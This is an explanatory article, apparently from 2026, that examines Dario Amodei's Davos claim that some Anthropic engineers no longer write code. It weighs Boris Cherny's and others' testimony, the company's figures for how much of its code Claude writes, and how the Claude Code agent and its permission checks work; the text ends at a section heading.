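# Anthropic engineers who say they no longer write code: Amodei's Davos claim and the evidence behind it

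## What did Dario Amodei say at Davos about engineers who no longer write code?

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had engineers who no longer write any code. He said they let the company's AI model write it and they edit the result. He then forecast that a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Both remarks spread quickly, often in stronger terms than he had used.

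Before Anthropic, Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (Small, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*). Anthropic presents itself as concerned with AI safety and sells mainly to businesses. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) put its value at $183 billion. Its product is Claude, a family of language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and can write prose or computer code on request. The newest Claude model at the time of the Davos meeting was Claude Opus 4.5.

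Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, is the tool engineers use to have Claude work on software. According to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product, it reads a company's code, edits the files and runs commands itself. With a chatbot, a person has to copy any code out of the answer and try it. Engineers call a system like Claude Code an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools.

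### One change to a program, from request to release

Writing code is only one part of changing a program. Suppose an online shop's sign-up page rejects any email address followed by a space, which phones sometimes add automatically. A customer complains, and an engineer gets a request to make the page accept these addresses.

The shop's codebase, all the program code it maintains, may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. GitHub, a service where many companies store their code, describes the usual procedure for changing it in its user guide. The engineer first creates a branch, a parallel copy where they can work without affecting the live version or disturbing anyone. In that copy, the engineer finds the lines that check email addresses and adds one that removes stray spaces. A careful engineer also adds a test, a few lines of code that submit an address with a space after it and confirm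 that the page accepts it. The engineer then saves the work as a commit, a record of the changes, who made them and when.

The engineer then opens a pull request to propose the change to colleagues and explain what problem it solves. Colleagues see a "diff", a display of the lines added and removed. In many companies, a server then automatically builds the program and runs all its tests, a practice GitHub's glossary lists as continuous integration. A failed test shows up on the pull request. Meanwhile, a colleague reads the change to look for faults, which is called code review, and may ask why the new line ignores spaces at the front of the address. The engineer fixes that in a second commit. Once the colleague approves, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared codebase. Some companies block merging without an approving review. Customers notice the difference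 when the shop releases the new version.

With Claude Code, the engineer can type the same complaint as an instruction in plain English. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which Claude gathers context, takes action and verifies the result. If told to fix failing tests, Claude might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. Each of these actions is a tool call, and Claude uses the result of one to choose the next. It can chain dozens of them in one session, which is a continuous piece of work between a person and the agent. It can also commit the changes if the engineer asks. The person can interrupt at any point, and decides in the settings how much Claude may do without permission. In the strictest mode for editing, Claude asks before every file edit and every command.

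So an engineer could handle the email complaint without typing any code and still have plenty to do. Someone has to decide that the page should accept these addresses, give the instruction, judge whether the change is right, and answer for it in review. Amodei's remark should be read with all of these steps in mind.

### The session with Hassabis

He made the remark in a half-hour panel called "The Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match a person at any intellectual task. The other speaker was Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated. The World Economic Forum later released the session as a podcast, with a transcript made by speech recognition software and a warning that it may contain errors. The transcript of Amodei's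 remark is probably accurate, though. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) includes another transcript that has the same words at this point, despite small differences elsewhere.

Several outlets called the panel an interview with *The Economist*, including *Entrepreneur*, in Small's article, and IBTimes UK, in *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* (2026). The mistake is understandable because the moderator was from *The Economist*, but it misdirects readers who want to check the wording. It also leaves out Hassabis, who was on the panel with Amodei and took a more cautious view.

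Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he stood by a forecast he had made in Paris the year before, that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model able to do everything a human can do, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. She did not ask about software engineers. Amodei said he did not expect to be far off. He said he had imagined that developers would build models that were good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster, in a loop where each generation would speed up the next.

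Amodei then cited the engineers as evidence that the loop had begun. According to the Forum's transcript, he said he has "engineers within Anthropic who say, I don't write any code anymore." Still speaking as the engineers, he continued, "I just let the model write the code. I edit it," and finished with "I do the things around it."

Amodei made his forecast immediately afterward. He began with "I think, I don't know," and then said "we might be" six to twelve months away from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". In the email example, end to end would mean everything from the complaint to the release. Six to twelve months from the day of the panel is July 2026 to January 2027.

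He then said that AI cannot speed up chip supply, chip manufacturing or model training. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty". He could easily see the loop taking a few years to close and found it very hard to see how it could take longer, but he guessed that it would go faster than people imagine.

The engineers' experience supports only one step in this argument, the claim that models have become good at coding. If working engineers at an AI company are content to let a model write their code, that is some evidence for the claim. But this doesn't show that the next model will arrive sooner, because an engineer can stop writing code and still take as long as before to finish a change.

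### What the sentence leaves open

Amodei began with "We are now", as if to describe the company as a whole, but broke off and said "I have engineers" instead. The sentence he finished is about some engineers, and it would be true whether there were two of them or two hundred. He did not say how many there are, what share of the staff they make up, which teams they belong to, how long they had worked this way, or what kind of code they are responsible for.

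Amodei's statement is also a report of what engineers told him, not a measurement, and those engineers work for the company that sells the tool they were praising. These facts alone don't make the report doubtful, since people generally know whether they have written any code lately. But the statement can't be turned into a figure for how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, because a few engineers who write nothing by hand could work alongside many who still write a good deal.

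The engineers in Amodei's remark still have work to do. They edit code, which is arguably a way of writing it, since someone who corrects three lines out of fifty has written three lines. "I don't write any code" is easy to reconcile with "I edit it" only if the corrections are slight or the engineer makes them by telling Claude what to change. "The things around it" is even vaguer. It could cover everything in the email example except the typing, including deciding what the page should do and reviewing the code before the merge, but Amodei did not specify.

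Much of this was lost in the reporting. Windows Central's *Engineers don't write code anymore* (2026) puts its title in quotation marks, although Amodei said nothing so general. The article itself quotes him properly. The headline of Finviz's *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months* (2026) ends with "I Don't Write Any Code Anymore", which makes it look as though Amodei was talking about himself. Finviz also reports him forecasting that the model will do most or all of "what we do", but both transcripts have "what SWEs do" (SWE is short for software engineer). A post on X that Windows Central reproduced dropped the words "most, maybe" and left only "all".

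More careful writers also cut the remark short. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, an article for *Fortune*, correctly wrote that "some engineers" at the company had stopped writing code. But her quotation ends at "I edit it", as do those in *Entrepreneur* and IBTimes UK, so all three leave out the engineers' mention of other work. Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, opened by stating without qualification that engineers at Anthropic "are no longer writing the code that powers their products". Later in the same article, she cites a company spokesperson who put the AI-written share at 70% to 90%, which implies that people still write 10% to 30% of the code.

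### The other versions of the remark

Amodei told the story again in Davos that week, to Emma Tucker, the editor-in-chief of *The Wall Street Journal*. Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) names her as the interviewer. They spoke before an audience at Journal House, the newspaper's venue in the town. The primary source is the *Journal*'s own video, and Chiang reproduces its captions in *Read With Me*, a blog post about the interview. The interview was apparently also on 20 January, since a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026) has matching quotations and places them "at Davos Tuesday".

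This time he said that "some engineers, some engineering leads" had "basically said to me" that they had given up writing code: "I just let Opus do the work and I edit it." This is more guarded than his wording on the panel, because "some" is now explicit and "basically" marks the quotation as a paraphrase. In many companies, leads spend much of their time on planning and review and write less code than the engineers they direct, so a lead who stops writing code gives up less than a junior engineer who does the same. The newsletter The AI Corner nevertheless printed the quotation under a heading that began "Anthropic Engineers Have Stopped Writing Code".

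Tucker asked whether governments and businesses were doing enough to prepare for AI, and Amodei answered "No". He expected very fast economic growth and high unemployment at the same time, perhaps growth of 5% to 10% a year with a tenth of the workforce out of a job. He used coding as an example of how that might happen. Anthropic had just built Cowork, a version of Claude Code for tasks other than programming, in a week and a half and almost entirely with Opus. Amodei said engineers still had things to do, and even if they did only 10% of the work they would have a job, or could "take a level up". But he said "that's not going to last forever". The 10% share of the work was hypothetical, not an estimate of what Anthropic's engineers do now.

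Amodei had been telling the story since at least the previous month. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem* quotes a version from the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, where he spoke on 3 December 2025, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) confirms. In that version, "internal people at Anthropic" told him that Claude Code writes "the first draft" and "all I do is edit it". They also said, "I don't open up an editor" (the program in which engineers type and change code). If the last remark is literally true, they must do much of their editing by telling Claude what to fix, which would resolve the awkwardness in the Davos wording. But it may just be a loose way of talking.

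Amodei did not identify anybody in any of these three versions. He came closer in a Bloomberg interview, also on 20 January. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), he said that the head of Claude Code had not written a line of code in two months, and that Claude wrote all the code while the human edited and reviewed it.

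## Which Anthropic engineers say this, and how many are they?

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, is the engineer Amodei described to Bloomberg. He has said publicly at least five times that he no longer writes code. Most of the other testimony comes from employees whom Anthropic quotes anonymously and from managers speaking for a whole team or range of products. Nobody appears to have published a count of Anthropic engineers who write no code by hand.

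### The statements in order of date

The earliest accounts are from August 2025, five months before Davos. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that month, and interviewed 53 of them, for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One interviewee, who had started by asking AI tools basic questions about a programming language and moved on to harder work, said, "Lately, I've been using Claude Code for all my coding." Another estimated that 70% or more of their work had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it from scratch. A third said they "basically always" let Claude make the first attempt at a coding problem.

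None of these three people said they had stopped writing code. Someone can use Claude Code for every task and still correct its work by hand, and a person who is 70% a reviewer may spend the other 30% writing. Other interviewees did write code, including one who left throwaway code to Claude but did anything "conceptually difficult" themselves. At the time, the interviewees were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, older models than the one Amodei's engineers had in January.

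The Claude Code team was further along. Adam Wolff, one of its engineers, gave a talk called *Engineering at AI Speed* at the QCon San Francisco software conference in 2025. The talk's summary says the team used its own tools to ship 90% of its production code, the code that customers run.

Cherny went further in a post that Willison (2025), a programmer, reproduced on his blog on 27 December. Cherny wrote that he had landed 259 pull requests in the previous thirty days, containing 497 commits that added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. He said, "Every single line was written by Claude Code + Opus 4.5." His totals work out to almost nine pull requests a day, each adding about 150 lines on average and removing nearly as many.

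*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports a reply Cherny posted on X a month later to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. Cherny said he had shipped 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before that, each written entirely by Claude. These counts were roughly two and a half and three times his December average, so they shouldn't be taken as his normal pace. In the same post, he wrote that he did not "even make small edits by hand", so for at least this engineer, "I edit it" presumably means telling Claude what to change.

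Cherny repeated the claim in a talk at Station F (*Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, Station F, 2026), in an interview with Platformer (*Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*), and at a *Fortune* conference (*The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, Lichtenberg, 2026). His statements can be checked against each other by working out from each one when he must have stopped writing code.

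| When he said it | Period without writing code | When he would have stopped | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "the last thirty days" | By late November 2025 | Willison |
| Late January 2026 | "two+ months" | By late November 2025 | Nolan |
| 11 March 2026 | "since November" | November 2025 | Station F |
| About May 2026 | "over six months" | By about November 2025 | Platformer |
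| June 2026 | "I think, eight months" | About October 2025 | Lichtenberg |

The first four agree with each other and with the two months that Amodei mentioned to Bloomberg on 20 January. The June version is off by about a month. It would mean that Cherny stopped writing code before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the model he had credited in December. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on AI-assisted programming, dates that release to November. Cherny said "I think", so he was probably counting loosely.

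Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's Labs group, made a wider claim at a Cisco summit on 3 February 2026. ITPro quotes him as saying that "for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". His claim was about products, and he did not say how many people worked on them or whether he wrote any code himself.

The next personal account comes from an anonymous employee quoted in Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, which covers how far AI is speeding up AI development. The employee had been "leaning hard into Claudifying" for about a year and said it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself". A note at the end of the article dates the staff quotations to May, so this person probably stopped around December 2025. The speaker is unlikely to be Cherny, whose own count had already passed six months. Anthropic calls the speaker only an "employee",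 so they could be either a researcher or an engineer.

Katelyn Lesse, head of platform engineering, made the broadest statement about a single team on 20 October 2026 at ObservabilityCON, an event run by the software company Grafana Labs. According to *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, she said that Claude writes all the code her team needs to develop and maintain its systems, and stressed that she meant all of it. The article gives her words in Chinese, so her English phrasing may have been slightly different. She did not say when the last of her engineers stopped writing code. Her engineers still design the systems and verify the results.

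### How many people this covers

In this record, only Cherny and the unnamed employee of June 2026 say that they themselves have stopped writing code. The interviewee who used Claude Code for everything may be a third. Lesse's statement could add many more. 杨, citing *Business Insider*, gives a team size of about 200 that summer, but that figure counts staff, some of whom may be managers or others who never wrote much code. The public testimony is therefore compatible with a handful of engineers or a couple of hundred, depending on how literally one takes a single sentence from their manager.

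Anthropic has had chances to count these engineers. Its 2025 questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to estimate how much of their work involved Claude or other AI tools, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%, but someone in the top band might still type a good deal of code. In October 2026 the company published two more studies of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Neither has a count among its key findings. The closest result, from *The AI expectations gap*, is that more than half of the staff surveyed thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of what they do now. This forecast covers all their work, not only coding, and doesn't show who has already stopped typing code.

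Some evidence suggests that not everyone at Anthropic had stopped writing code. In June 2026 the company wrote that once Claude's code was as good as people's, "humans will stop writing code entirely". The future tense suggests that some staff were still writing it. Anthropic measured Claude's share of its code at above 80% in May, which is also consistent with some staff writing code, although people did not type every remaining line.

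A count would also have to settle who is an engineer. Cherny told Platformer that everyone on his team now codes, including the designer, the product manager, and a manager who had not coded in 15 years. These people started producing code because Claude writes it for them, so if they write none by hand, they haven't given anything up. Counting them would inflate the number of engineers who have changed how they work, which is what Amodei was talking about.

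"No longer writes code" also refers to paid work. Cherny said a colleague, Lena, still writes C++ by hand at weekends because she enjoys it.

### How typical they are

Cherny's experience is a poor guide to the average engineer's. He built the first version of Claude Code himself and told Platformer that he then spent every night and weekend on it, so few people can know better what to ask of it or how to recover when it goes wrong. Lichtenberg similarly warns that companies shouldn't expect their own staff to match Jared Sumner, a programmer who used Claude to rewrite a large piece of software in six days, because Sumner had created that software and knew it better than anyone else.

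Cherny also works on code that suits the model. When Casey Newton of Platformer said in an interview with him that agents can still be bad at the judgment coding requires, Cherny called the criticism "totally right". He said people had taken his remark that coding was "solved" out of context, and he had meant only "the kinds of coding that I do". Claude Code is fairly new, and he described the company's desktop and mobile apps as "small, simple codebases". For customers with very large and complicated codebases, such as NASA, he said "it's not solved yet", because the model still makes mistakes.

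Lesse's account is short but important because her team maintains Anthropic's core services, its developer tools and the infrastructure under its products. Other teams depend on that software, and a fault in it could affect many customers at once. If Claude writes all of this code too, the practice has spread well beyond the new and simple programs Cherny described.

Her evidence also has limits, because the head of a team of 200 sees plans, results and problems, and could easily miss an engineer fixing a few lines by hand. She also spoke nine months after Davos, when Anthropic had released several stronger models. Her statement makes it more plausible that Amodei was describing the start of a real change, but it can't show how common it was in January for engineers to write no code.

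The 2025 interviewees came from more varied teams and gave more mixed accounts. They were not a random sample either, because Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. It acknowledged that staff with strong feelings about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to respond.

### The seller's interest

Like the engineers Amodei cited, nearly everyone quoted here works for the company that sells the tool. Anthropic's employees generally also hold a stake in the company, so they stand to gain if customers and investors are impressed. In the week of the Davos meeting, Anthropic was reportedly planning to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, nearly double the previous year's $183 billion, according to Nolan's earlier article.

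Many of Anthropic's business customers pay software engineers high salaries, so an Anthropic engineer who never needs to write code is an excellent advertisement to them. According to Lichtenberg, Cherny said at the *Fortune* conference in June that he hadn't written a line of code by hand in eight months, and in the same conversation advised buyers worried about the cost of Claude Code to compare it with the cost of having an engineer do the same work.

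The interest also affects which statements the public hears. Almost all of this testimony is volunteered, and an engineer who has stopped writing code has a good story for a conference or for X, while one who still writes a third of it by hand has little reason to say so. The unnamed employee of June 2026 was speaking in an internal discussion and so had less reason to impress customers, but Anthropic chose the remark for an article arguing that AI is speeding up the company's work. Participants in the 2025 study had to give their names on the questionnaire, and Anthropic warned that this may have made them too positive about Claude. The Platformer interviewer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

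Some of the claims seem to have been rounded up. In January, Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, but Anthropic's spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. Cherny has also said repeatedly that Claude Code writes 100% of its own code. Nolan reported that the spokesperson's figure for that product was about 90%, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) still put Claude's share of the team's code at roughly 90% in October. An enthusiast might round 90% up to 100%, but doing so leaves out any engineers who still write code.

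None of this gives much reason to doubt what Cherny says about his own coding. His dates mostly agree, and his colleagues could check his pull request numbers against the company's records. His statements about everyone else deserve less trust, because they are estimates and the company's own figures are lower.

Anthropic's engineers are also better placed as witnesses than outsiders, because they use new models before the public can and see what happens to the code afterward, including the failures. They talk about those failures too. Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's services running, gave a talk at QCon London in 2026, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, on using Claude when those services break. Its summary says that Claude is very good at reading logs but still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence, and can't replace human judgment. A sales pitch would probably have left out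 those limits. The experience of no longer writing code isn't limited to Anthropic's employees. In *November Inflection*, a programmer who had written code for almost four decades dates his own last lines to late 2025.

Early access puts these engineers in a better position to report what the newest models can do, but it also makes them less representative of other programmers. Anthropic warned that the findings of its 2025 study probably didn't carry over to other organizations. Its staff had the latest tools, many were early adopters, and they could ask the people who built Claude Code for help in person.

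## How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write?

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic published the figure that June in *When AI builds itself*, and said the share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. Its executives and engineers have given higher percentages, some much earlier, and have rarely explained what they were counting.

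### The forecast of March 2025

Ten months before Davos, Amodei said in an interview that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months" and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what the program should do and make the overall design decisions. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, quotes these remarks. It points out that people often misreport the twelve-month forecast as something he expected, when he only said it "may" happen.

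The forecast put the 90% mark between June and September 2025, and the possible move to essentially all code in March 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant software in general, the forecast was much too high. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the US on GitHub. She also reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the company's share at about 30%, but he said this in April 2025, a month after the forecast and too early to test it.

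In September 2025, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and complained that people thought his forecast was wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. His complaint is fair, since Claude could write 90% of the code without replacing 90% of the engineers. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he argued that the 10% of the job left to people "expands to be 100% of what people do". But his range of 70% to 90% was too wide to settle whether the forecast had come true, since people would still be writing 30% of the code at the low end and 10% at the high end.

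Amodei was bolder that autumn, when he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered "on many teams" and added "not uniformly". This is a weaker claim, because if many teams are at 90% and the others are lower, the company as a whole is below 90%. Journalists mostly reported the "absolutely true" statement.

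### Redwood Research's estimate

A little over seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research concluded that the claim was false for Anthropic as a whole. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. Wolff's figure of 90% for the Claude Code team, from the same year, is consistent with those estimates.

The 50% estimate is an informed guess that Redwood Research based on private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public remarks. It cites no measurements of the codebase. Its sources didn't all agree. At The Curve, an AI conference, an Anthropic employee had said that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Redwood calls "straightforwardly false".

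The disagreement is largely about which code to count. Engineers write a lot of code that they never merge, such as a ten-line script they run once to rename some files. Redwood Research thought AI's share at Anthropic was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one includes all code that was at all useful. It preferred to count merged lines because most people mean something like that when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

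An AI company also has to decide whether to count code that no engineer would have written. Models produce large amounts of code during training, for example when they attempt thousands of programming exercises and the developers reward the successful attempts. A company that counted these exercises could report a share near 100%. Redwood Research excluded code produced during training, along with code that serves only as training data. It included extra code that staff would not have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of thing people do write, such as a web page for viewing experiment results.

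Redwood Research also estimated how late the forecast would be. It took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's middle guess was about four and a half months, and it expected the 90% mark to take nine to fifteen months instead, until between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, the fourteenth month, was "more than 80%". So the first half of the forecast came true late at Anthropic, if it had come true at all by then. The second half, that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026, had not come true by this measure.

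The analysis criticizes Amodei's handling of the result more than the forecast itself. It argues that he had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was progressing quickly, and that readers shouldn't put much trust in his offhand statements about such figures. It calls for Anthropic to publish the share somewhere more official, with an exact account of what the company measured.

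### From a range to a measurement

In January 2026, nine days after the Davos panel, Nolan reported the spokesperson's company-wide range of 70% to 90%. Amodei had given the same range in September, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If engineers were typing less and less code over those months, the share should have risen. Most likely, both ranges were loose estimates, wide enough to hide a large increase.

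The June figure is better because Anthropic explains in a footnote what it counts. The figure is the percentage of lines merged to production (the code behind the company's working products and systems) that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic also explains in the footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research had drawn the same distinction the year before.

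News outlets chose different figures from the two percentages in one article. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) used the measured figure, while The Decoder's headline used "over 90" percent. A reader who saw both might conclude that one outlet had made a mistake or that the share had jumped within days.

A post that spread on social media wrongly claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traced the number to the June article and pointed out that it is a share of code, not of engineers.

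Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer company-wide percentage of merged lines. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers of its models, said Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That phrase could mean 80% or 95%. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a newer figure, from September, but it is a share of research and development work and can't be compared with a share of lines.

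### What the 80% leaves out

Anthropic calls its figure conservative for two reasons. First, the software that identifies Claude's lines misses some of them, so they are counted in the remainder. Second, the remainder includes code that neither Claude nor a person wrote. Many software projects contain files generated by an ordinary program, such as a list of the exact version of every outside component the project uses. These files can be very long.

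Suppose Anthropic merges 1,000 lines and its pipeline credits 820 of them to Claude. Of the other 180, an ordinary program generated 80, Claude wrote 30 that the pipeline missed, and people typed 70, or 7% of the total. Anthropic would report Claude's share as 82%. Without the 80 generated lines, Claude's actual share would be 850 of 920, or 92%. The measured figure and the leaders' estimate could both be right, even without counting any scripts or experiments.

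These numbers are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the real ones, so the correction could be large or trivial. There may also be errors in the other direction, which the company doesn't discuss. An engineer might rewrite half of a line that Claude drafted, or Claude might run the program that generates one of those long files. If the pipeline counts all of this as Claude's work, Claude's reported share is too high. Still, "more than 80%" is probably a fair minimum for the proportion of merged lines that people did not type, because that proportion includes the generated files whoever gets credit for them.

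This partly answers Redwood Research's request. Anthropic has said what it counts and why it thinks the count is too low. But it hasn't explained how the pipeline recognizes Claude's work or how many lines it misses, and nobody outside the company can check the result.

### Why the share is a poor guide to speed

Redwood Research guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done when AI writes 90% of their code, far short of the tenfold gain that the share alone might suggest. AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises the share much more than it raises useful output. For example, if an engineer writes 100 necessary lines by hand each week and has Claude add 900 lines for a chart that nobody looks at, Claude's share is 90% but the engineer has achieved almost nothing extra. Engineers at an AI company may also use the model for tasks they could do just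 as quickly themselves, to learn how to use it or to test their own product.

A reader who commented on the analysis found this hard to believe. The reader argued that if the count covers only committed code, a gain that small would mean the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way. The reader said engineers at good companies are responsible for whatever they put in a pull request, and would have been surprised by anything less than a fourfold gain.

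The objection has some force, since code review should keep out most bad code. But code can be well made and still not be worth much. The chart in the example might work perfectly and pass review. Even with review, engineers still have other work to do, such as deciding what the program should do.

There is a little evidence on how well lines of code track work. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared the lines one technical staff member committed each day in January with estimates of how long that day's tasks would take. The lines explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates. METR wasn't surprised that the connection was no stronger, because some lines are much harder to write than others, and people may commit code on a later day or never commit it. This was one person over one month, so the exact figure doesn't matter much. But if even the number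 of lines is only a rough guide to how much work someone did, the percentage that came from Claude is a rougher one.

Anthropic's judgment is closer to Redwood Research's guess than to the reader's. According to Benzinga, the company said in the August report that described Claude as writing a large majority of merged code that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. Research involves a lot of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try, so engineering may have sped up more. Even so, a company can evidently have AI write most of its code without doubling the pace of the work the code is for.

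### What the share shows about engineers

The viral post about 80% of engineers confused the share of lines Claude writes with the share of engineers who write no code by hand, and the two can differ widely. At a hypothetical company with ten engineers, three write nothing by hand and each merge 1,000 lines a week, all from Claude. The other seven each merge 300 lines a week and write half of them by hand. Claude writes about 79% of the company's merged lines, but only 30% of its engineers write no code by hand.

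| Group | Engineers | Lines merged by each | Total lines | Lines from Claude | Lines written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write nothing by hand | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Write half by hand | 7 | 300 | 2,100 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Whole company | 10 | 510 on average | 5,100 | 4,050 | 1,050 |

Claude wrote 4,050 of the 5,100 merged lines, or 79%, yet seven in ten engineers still write code every week. Claude's share is high mainly because the three engineers who rely entirely on it merge far more code than everyone else.

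Suppose Claude also writes 4,900 lines of throwaway scripts that week, which nobody merges. If the company's chief executive counts them, Claude has written 8,950 of 10,000 lines, or about 90%, even though the engineers haven't changed how they work. Both percentages are accurate, and they differ by about as much as Anthropic's measured figure and its leaders' estimate.

The same 79% could occur with anywhere from none to nearly all of the engineers having stopped writing code. If all ten engineers merged 510 lines each and wrote 105 of them by hand, none would have stopped. If nine engineers merged 450 lines each, all written by Claude, and the tenth merged 1,050 lines written by hand, nine of the ten would have stopped.

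A low share would be more informative than a high one. If engineers write nothing by hand, all their merged lines come from Claude, so their share of the company's code can't be larger than Claude's. When Claude's share was in the low single digits, these engineers could have produced only a few lines in every hundred. Unless they merged very little, there can't have been many of them. By May 2026, Claude's share had risen above 80%, so it no longer ruled out much. The increase made it possible for Amodei's story to be true of many of his engineers, but it doesn't show how many.

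The 80% figure doesn't even show that engineers type less code than they used to. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of it. Someone who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 would be left, more than the original 100. Engineers would type less than before only if they wrote under 12.5% of the merged lines. They probably do, but that conclusion rests on what they say about their own work and on a guess about how much of the remaining 20% is machine-generated.

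The October 2026 study of employment at Anthropic by Wilmers and colleagues provides better evidence about people. According to 박's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, they compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted engineers as adopters from the first month they used an agent at least five times. The 74 make up 28% of the engineers in the comparison, though not necessarily 28% of all Anthropic's engineers, and some may have adopted agents since. An engineer could also easily use an agent five times in a month while typing most of their code.

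The researchers also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and folder of the codebase. They could do this only because some employees, like the seven engineers in the example, were producing both kinds side by side. The comparison also shows that Anthropic can separate the two kinds of code for each person, month by month, so it seems to have most of the data it would need to count the engineers who no longer write any code.

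## What does an engineer do when Claude writes the code?

An engineer who has Claude write the code still decides what the software should do, gives Claude the background it needs, agrees on a plan with it, sets up tests to catch mistakes, and asks for corrections until the change is ready to submit. In 2025, engineers at Anthropic often watched Claude closely and finished the code themselves. By late 2026, Claude was doing much more between human decisions, and one person often had several tasks going at once.

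### How a coding agent works inside

A language model can only produce text, so Claude Code pairs it with an ordinary program that can open files and run tests. When the engineer at the online shop types in the complaint about email addresses with a space at the end, the program sends the model the complaint and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one, perhaps to search the codebase for the lines that check email addresses. The program runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop continues until the model answers without requesting a tool, which normally means it has finished, or until it needs a person.

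Claude Code has few tools, and its makers chose them with some care. Cat Wu, its head of product, and Thariq Shihipar, who works on it with her, discussed the reasons on stage at a conference for AI engineers (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026, *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture*). Shihipar said they had removed the special search tools because the model can search through Bash, a standard command line that also runs tests and other commands. They kept a separate tool for editing files so that the program can show the engineer a proposed change for approval. Another tool lets the model stop and ask the engineer a question.

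Because the model only requests actions, a person or another model can check each request before the program carries it out. In the early days of Claude Code, a person did this, and Wu remembered reading every permission prompt and often refusing. In January 2026, Anthropic's staff began using Auto Mode, in which another Claude model compares the proposed action with the conversation. For example, Auto Mode should allow a command that uploads code to GitHub if the engineer asked for the upload, but block it if the engineer said not to upload. Wu said nearly everyone at Anthropic used Auto Mode, but conceded when Willison pressed her that it doesn't catch everything.

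### From the goal to an agreed plan

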